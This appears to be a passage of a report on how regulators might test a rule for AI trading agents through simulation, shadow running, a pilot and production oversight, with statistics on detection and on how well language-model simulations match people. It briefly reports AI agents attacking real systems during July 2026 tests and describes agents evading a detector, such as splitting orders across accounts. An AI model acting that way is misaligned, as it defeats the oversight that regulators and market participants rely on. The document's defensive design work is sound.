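| ReguSim and TradeGauntlet | Gates and detectors | Language-model and scripted traders | Luo and colleagues; Nandi and colleagues | Only TradeGauntlet, against one day's share prices |
| *Institutional AI* | A rule with fines | Language-model firms | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | No |
| Runs on a fund | Behaviour, with no rule | Learning and language-model investors | Anand and colleagues | No |
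| July 2026 hacking tests | Products | Advanced AI agents | OpenAI; the UK AI Security Institute | Agents attacked real systems, which the testers hadn't intended |
| FCA programmes | Products | Synthetic data or real customers | Firms, with the FCA | Yes in live testing, but the evaluation isn't out yet |
| AI Act sandboxes | Products | Varies by sandbox | Companies, with national authorities | Few public results |

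Only the tick-size cases compared a forecast about a rule with what happened in a real market, and the traders there were people and conventional software. Some experiments applied rules to AI agents, but none took a rule through all four stages, so any plan for doing that is partly guesswork.

### A plan for one rule

The table gives a possible plan for a regulator that wants to cap the total number of shares an AI agent may leave in the order book and add a spoofing detector. The thresholds and signatories are suggestions, and the last column shows which parts are based on evidence and which are inference.

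| Stage | Pass condition | Who signs | What sends the rule back | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The controls catch every planted breach in 300 independent scenarios, each type of honest trader keeps at least 95% of its volume, and both results hold across models and price responses | A tester who neither wrote the rule nor sells the software | A missed breach, a new loophole, or a result that reverses under another reasonable assumption | Experiments support the checks. The numbers are inference |
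| Shadow running | Staff can review each day's alerts that day, and the detector still catches planted breaches | The head of the team that will handle the alerts | A backlog, or alerts concentrated on one type of honest firm | Mostly arithmetic. None of the cases shadow-ran a rule on live data |
| Pilot | Harm or attempted breaches fall relative to a comparison group, at an acceptable cost | The regulator, with an outside evaluator | A breached safety limit, or a comparison group that the rule has also affected | The US tick-size pilot supports the design. Its use for AI agents is inference |
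| Production oversight | Monitoring, appeals and rollback all work in a rehearsal before launch | A named official who can switch the rule off | A change in the rule, the AI agents or the market, or worsening results | The 2026 incidents support the monitoring. The rest is inference |

Singh and colleagues explain that one stage can't replace another because each drops an assumption that the previous one relied on. Unlike a fixed set of test questions, a simulation lets the AI system's actions change its surroundings, but it assumes that those surroundings are realistic. A field trial drops that assumption, and continuous monitoring drops the further assumption that conditions will stay the same. At each hand-over, Singh and colleagues want testers to state which new assumption they are testing and what will limit the damage if it is false. Their sequence is designed mainly for robots and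 industrial systems, and it doesn't include shadow running.

### Setting the pass conditions

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, sets out a method for designing tests like these. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". NIST announced the draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. An organisation following the method builds an assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on the concepts it wants to measure, called "Blocks".

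Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the method's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. These are steps in designing and interpreting a single assessment, so a regulator could go through all four during simulation and again during the pilot. For the order cap, the regulator might first decide that the aim is to stop misleading orders without driving away market makers. The regulator would then choose measures for both parts of that aim, run the tests, and ask which questions the results leave unanswered.

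The draft sets no standard list of tests that every AI system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, approves of this because organisations often become good at completing an assessment without checking that it covers the right risk. He also reports that the draft warns about Goodhart's law, under which a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it. This risk is another reason to keep some of the 300 scenarios secret from vendors.

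The framework assesses AI systems, not the rules that govern them. A regulator can adapt it by treating the gate or detector as the system under test, but the draft contains no guidance on how many honest orders it is acceptable to block.

A regulator also has to decide whether a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, scores AI agents from 0 to 100 on four measures: behaviour in tests, the quality of their instructions and tools, compliance, and governance. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with a company that makes software for such assessments, combines them with a geometric mean, which penalises a single low score more than an ordinary average does. An agent that scores 95 on three measures and 30 on governance would get

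$$(95 \times 95 \times 95 \times 30)^{1/4} \approx 71$$

compared with an ordinary average of 79. But 71 still looks respectable for an agent that nobody properly controls. The index therefore adds hard blocks, which stop a release whatever the total, and it never counts missing evidence as a pass.

Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a claim as only as strong as its weakest evidence. In one of their examples, an attack detector for a water-treatment testbed has strong logs and isolation but weak evidence that it would work at another plant, so the claim that it protects other plants is weak. Supervision rules should be judged the same way, because a gate that stops every breach but also shuts out the large market makers has failed.

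### Simulation

Testers should first check that the software applies the rule its authors meant. Two programmers can code the written rule independently, and a tester can then compare the two programs' results on borderline cases, such as a cancellation that arrives just before a new order. This takes little work and would probably find mistakes, since language models wrote faulty programs for Beijing's bonus-share rule.

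The tester then plants known breaches and counts how many get through. A clean result proves less than it seems to, as the example of the AI debt adviser showed. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

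The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the tester writes ten scenarios and runs each one 30 times with different random numbers. That makes 300 runs, but if every run of a scenario ends the same way, the tester has only ten independent results. The formula then gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, so a control that fails in a quarter of all situations could still produce a perfect record.

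Most cases fall somewhere in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario and $m$ is the number of runs per scenario, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the limit is around 14%. A tester can't estimate the correlation from a perfect record, because the results don't vary. Counting scenarios instead of runs is safer. Even 300 different scenarios only support a claim about situations like the ones the tester thought of.

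The tester should set separate limits for each type of honest trader, since an average can hide a rule that ruins one kind of business, as TradeGauntlet's false alerts showed. The tester should also repeat every test with other models and other assumptions about how prices respond. If a cap of 1,000 shares beats a cap of 2,000 under one plausible price response and loses under another, the simulation hasn't shown which cap is better. More runs won't settle the question, so the regulator needs data on how real prices respond.

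The person who signs off should come from outside the team that wrote the rule, because people who write a rule tend to test for the breaches they already had in mind.

### Whether language-model agents behave like the people they replace

Many researchers doubt that a language model acts enough like a person or a firm for such results to mean much. But if a broker's customers let a particular model trade for them, a simulated trader with the same model, prompt and tools is practically a copy of what the rule will govern. The doubt matters more for everyone else in the simulation, such as human traders who respond to the cap or managers who decide what the agents should aim for.

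Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language models to represent people. Many relied on someone's opinion that the agents were believable. They argue that even the most rigorous studies didn't adequately show that the simulation was accurate enough for its purpose. One study reproduced the tendency of Reddit users to follow earlier votes, but the effect was stronger among the agents than among people. A central bank that used such agents to study herding might therefore overestimate its danger.

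*Too Human to Model* (2025) objects that language-model agents are too detailed to be a useful simplification and too artificial to explain how people behave. Collver's random traders couldn't adapt, which made his results easy to explain. A language-model trader might change its behaviour because of the rule itself, the rule's wording, or text about market makers in its training data.

#### Right on average, wrong in the details

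A simulation can match people's average behaviour and still get individuals wrong. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models play a game that hundreds of human volunteers had already played. In each round, every player chose either to cooperate with all its neighbours in a network or to defect. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player earned 7 by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Players earned nothing from neighbours who defected.

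A version of Llama 4 matched people most closely. Its cooperation also fell early and then settled. When the players were arranged in a grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and the agents in 29.1%. But the agents varied much less, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 17.0 for people. If cooperation rates in both groups followed a bell curve, about 9% of people and almost no agents would have cooperated in more than 60% of rounds.

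Too little variety among simulated agents is a serious problem for testing rules, because a limit mostly affects unusual participants. A cap could appear to affect nobody in a simulation when it would shut out one in ten real traders. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random brought some of the results closer to human results, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people.

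#### Bubbles in some models and not in others

Experiments with artificial markets have produced conflicting evidence on how closely AI traders behave like people. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models priced an asset close to its true value, with only muted bubbles and less varied strategies than people use. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found familiar human habits in a similar market. Its AI traders sold shares that had risen, held shares that had fallen, and expected recent price movements to continue. As in the classic experiments with people, excess buy orders tended to come before price rises.

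In their simulation, the AI traders' orders closely followed their forecasts, whereas human investors often fail to act on their own forecasts. A public warning that changed expectations would therefore probably look more effective in the simulation than it would be on human investors.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, offer a likely reason for the disagreement, which is that models differ. They had six agents at a time forecast the price of an asset worth 60. The average forecast, $\bar{p}^e$, largely determines the price:

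$$p = \frac{\bar{p}^e + 3}{1.05}$$

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects the 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so optimistic forecasts are almost self-fulfilling.

Human groups had produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Five of the 15 models formed bubbles. Qwen3-14B's bubbles were roughly as large as the human ones, but they took about 7 periods to peak, compared with 16 for people. They then took about 9 periods to lose half their value, compared with 3 for people. A regulator who used these agents to decide when a trading halt should begin and end would probably get both wrong for human traders.

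Mixing the models made the market less predictable. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random numbers. Only two of the six had formed bubbles in markets of their own copies, but about half the mixed runs produced one. A tester who stopped after three runs would have had roughly a one in nine chance of seeing no bubbles. Some models also changed their behaviour in response to the others. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60 in a market of its own copies, but it started chasing trends when the other five agents did, and made the bubbles sharper.

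#### The layout of a prompt

Even the layout of the instructions can greatly change the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents to play ten rounds of a cooperation game strategically for the highest payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this instruction was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about the same for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about one point for DeepSeek V3.2, so a tester who checked only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

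Other choices mattered much less. For example, changing how the agents saw the history of the game had only small effects. So the simulations' results depend on only some details, and nobody can tell which ones without testing them.

#### What the defenders say

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that the difficulties are real but that better methods and models will reduce them. That may be right in the long run, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to choose a cap this year.

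Ye and colleagues would match the amount of checking to the claim. Using a simulation to suggest an idea requires little checking, explaining why something happens requires more, and recommending a policy requires the most. They agree with some defenders of simulation that every method is sensitive to its set-up, including surveys and experiments on people, but reply that those fields have routine checks for the problem and simulation with language models doesn't.

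A more modest defence is to treat the results only as hypotheses. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulation of the market for AI models. Language models represent institutions, including AI companies, investors and a regulator, while the customers and the market follow fixed rules. In the simulation, keeping test questions secret brought most benchmark scores closer to users' satisfaction but moved a few further away. The paper presents this as something to investigate, not a forecast. Institutions may be easier to imitate than individuals because they write down their aims and reasons, but the simulation doesn't show that real institutions would make the same choices.

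This defence goes further than it seems to, because a test can be used both to find faults in a rule and to estimate its costs. If an agent finds a way round the cap, such as splitting its orders between two accounts, the loophole exists as long as the real rule and the real exchange also allow it, even if the agent doesn't think like a trader. But if the agents find no loophole, or lose only 3% of their volume, the result is reliable only to the extent that they resemble real traders. Language-model agents are therefore already useful for finding faults but much less reliable for estimating costs. Larooij and Törnberg cite a standard that allows for this difference, under which a model needs to be only as accurate as its purpose requires.

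#### Checks a tester can afford

Before testing a new rule, the tester should check whether the agents reproduce the known response to an old one. For example, if an exchange once lowered its maximum order size, the simulated traders should split their orders about as much as the real ones did. The tester should compare how much the traders differ and how they react to one another, as well as their average behavior.

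The tester can then vary the details that shouldn't matter. Three prompt layouts, four models, three price responses and two versions of the cap make 72 combinations. At 30 runs each, the total is 2,160, about as many as Nandi and colleagues ran in some of their TradeGauntlet experiments. If changing the prompt layout changes which cap works better, Ye and colleagues would call the result "implementation-sensitive", and it shouldn't be carried into the next stage.

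### Shadow running

A simulation can't show how many false alerts a detector will raise on real trading, because the testers invented the honest traders. Breaches may also be far rarer than in the first section's trading-day example, where one order in 200 broke the rule. Suppose one session in 10,000 breaks the rule, and the detector catches 95% of those while raising a false alert on 1% of the others. In a million sessions:

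| | Sessions that break the rule | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alerts | 95 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,094 alerts, 95 are correct, or 0.94%. Catching all 100 breaches would hardly help, because correct alerts would still make up less than 1% of the 10,099 total. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alert rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or roughly one false alert per 10,500 honest sessions.

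Whether this is tolerable depends on how much harm the breaches do and how much time the staff have. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing every alert takes about 1,700 hours, or 18 hours for each breach caught. That may be a good use of time if each breach costs investors millions, but not if each breach is a late form. The head of the review team should sign off, because that person knows how many alerts the staff can read properly.

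A second check can help. If it keeps 90% of the correct alerts and removes 95% of the false ones, about 86 correct alerts and 500 false ones remain, so nearly 15% of the remaining alerts are correct. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both checks use language models that mistake busy market makers for spoofers, the second won't remove those false alerts.

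Shadow running also has to last long enough to show that false alerts are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alert rate is below 0.0095% would take about 31,500 independent honest sessions with no false alerts. The period should include some volatile days, when honest traders cancel far more orders than usual.

Missed breaches are harder to count. In this example, the detector misses five breaches in a million sessions. If staff reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen sessions without alerts, they would have about a 0.5% chance of finding any of the five. A better test is to add known breaches to a copy of the live data and see whether the detector catches them, although this again tests only the kinds of breach that someone thought of.

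A gate is harder to shadow-run than a detector. Suppose it would have blocked an agent's order to buy shares at 10 a.m. In a shadow run the order still goes through, so the gate's decisions for the rest of the day apply to an agent holding shares it wouldn't otherwise have. The first block in each session is therefore the most reliable one to count. Shadow running also can't show how traders will respond to the rule, because nobody is adapting to it yet.

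### Pilot

A pilot is the first chance to see how people and AI agents respond to a rule that affects them. The regulator should choose at random who comes under the rule and keep running it in shadow mode for everyone else. It can then compare the orders the gate blocked in the first group with those it would have blocked in the second. If attempts to place such orders fall only in the group under the rule, the rule has probably changed behaviour.

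The two groups must not affect each other. In the US tick-size pilot, market makers apparently moved from the control stocks to the test stocks, and AI agents could move even faster. If the cap applies to half the agents trading a share, the other half may take over the large orders. The regulator can reduce this problem by assigning closely related shares together. It can also apply the cap to a tenth of the agents in some sets of shares and half in others, to see whether the effect changes as the cap covers more agents.

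A pilot is better at measuring costs than rare harms. If each group has 50,000 sessions and one session in 10,000 would break the rule, the regulator can expect about five breaches in the group without it. Even if the rule prevents half of them, the difference could easily be due to chance. The pass condition should therefore rely on measures that yield more data, such as attempted breaches, honest traders' volume and the spread that other traders pay.

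The regulator should write the stopping rule before the pilot begins. It might end the pilot if spreads widen by more than 10% relative to the comparison group, or if any type of honest trader loses a fifth of its volume. How often someone checks these limits matters too. If staff test each week's new data at the usual 5% significance level for ten weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

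$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

even if the rule does no harm. Testing at 0.5% each week reduces this to about 5%, but it also makes real harm slower to detect. For severe harm, the regulator may prefer to stop early and accept some false alarms.

The regulator should sign off at the end because it will be accountable for the rule. An outside evaluator should also sign off, since officials who have spent a year on a pilot have an interest in calling it a success.

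### Production oversight

Once the rule covers everyone, there is no comparison group, and the regulator needs other ways to notice if the rule stops working. It can send a fixed set of known breaches through a copy of the detector every day. If the detector caught 98 of 100 last month and catches 90 now, something has changed. The regulator should replace some of the cases regularly so that vendors can't tune their products to them.

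A fall in alerts could mean that agents are behaving better, that they have found a way round the detector, or that someone has switched it off. OpenAI had monitors that it hadn't turned on for its July tests, so the daily check should also confirm that each control is running.

Firms need a way to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. If reviewers overturn a growing share of decisions, the rule probably needs revision. But small firms may not have the time to appeal, so a low number of appeals doesn't prove the rule is fair. Reviewers should also check a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged.

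Rollback means returning to the previous version of the rule, and it requires more than keeping a copy of the old software. Existing orders can stay as they are if the regulator raises the cap from 800 shares back to 1,000, but if it lowers the cap from 1,000 back to 800, an agent may already have 900 shares on offer, and the rule has to specify whether the exchange cancels the excess. Rehearsing the rollback with synthetic orders would reveal whether that provision is missing. The person who signs off should have the authority to order a rollback without calling a committee.

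Different changes call for different amounts of retesting. These are again suggestions:

| What changed | Where to start again |
|---|---|
| The rule's wording or threshold | Simulation |
| An AI agent's model, prompt or tools | The standard simulation scenarios, then a short shadow run |
| The detector | Known breaches first, then shadow running |
| The market, such as a new type of trader | Shadow running, with a new simulation if false alerts rise |
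| How participants respond to the rule | Simulation of the new behaviour, then a new pilot if the rule has to change |

The second row is the hardest to enforce because it depends on vendors announcing their updates. The rule should therefore require firms to get notice of updates and to record which model version made each decision.

### When four stages take too long

AI may change faster than a regulator can complete this plan. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their main model in a paper from May 2026, and by October Luo and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra. A year-long pilot could easily produce results about agents that hardly anyone still uses.

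Delay can also make a rule less effective. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that timing matters as much as content, because a rule that would have worked early may fail once companies have settled into established practices. If brokers spend two years building products around agents that place large orders, a cap will be far more expensive and meet more resistance. Paz's evidence comes from research on why engineering students drop out, so applying it to AI is an analogy. Paz also recommends simulating how people will adapt before a rule takes effect, which is a reason to do the first stage quickly rather than skip it.

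Most of the plan can be carried out quickly. Once the scenarios exist, a computer can rerun them whenever a vendor releases a new model. Shadow running affects nobody, so it can start before the simulations finish. Conditions that describe behaviour also last longer than tests that depend on a particular model. The order cap, for example, applies to any agent that sends an order, regardless of the agent's software. NIST's *Outline* of a proposed standard for AI testing similarly puts specific methods in an appendix because they are so varied and some are still immature. NIST could then replace a method without rewriting the standard.

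The pilot is the slow part because traders need time to adapt, and a computer can't speed that up. But testing doesn't always cause the delay. The SEC's half-cent tick will take about three years to go from adoption to compliance, longer than the whole five-cent pilot lasted.

If waiting would be dangerous, the regulator can introduce a temporary gate after a short simulation and run the other stages while it is in force. This makes most sense when the possible harm is severe and hard to undo, and the gate is easy to lift. An order cap fits fairly well, because a trader whose order it wrongly blocks can usually send a smaller one. But a rule that closes customers' accounts doesn't, because some customers may miss a rent payment before anyone corrects a wrongful closure.

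A temporary rule needs an expiry date, or it will probably become permanent without passing a test. The regulator could set the cap to lapse after six months unless the shadow run and the pilot support it. The regulator would then have a reason to finish the tests, and firms that dislike the cap would have a reason to supply the data.
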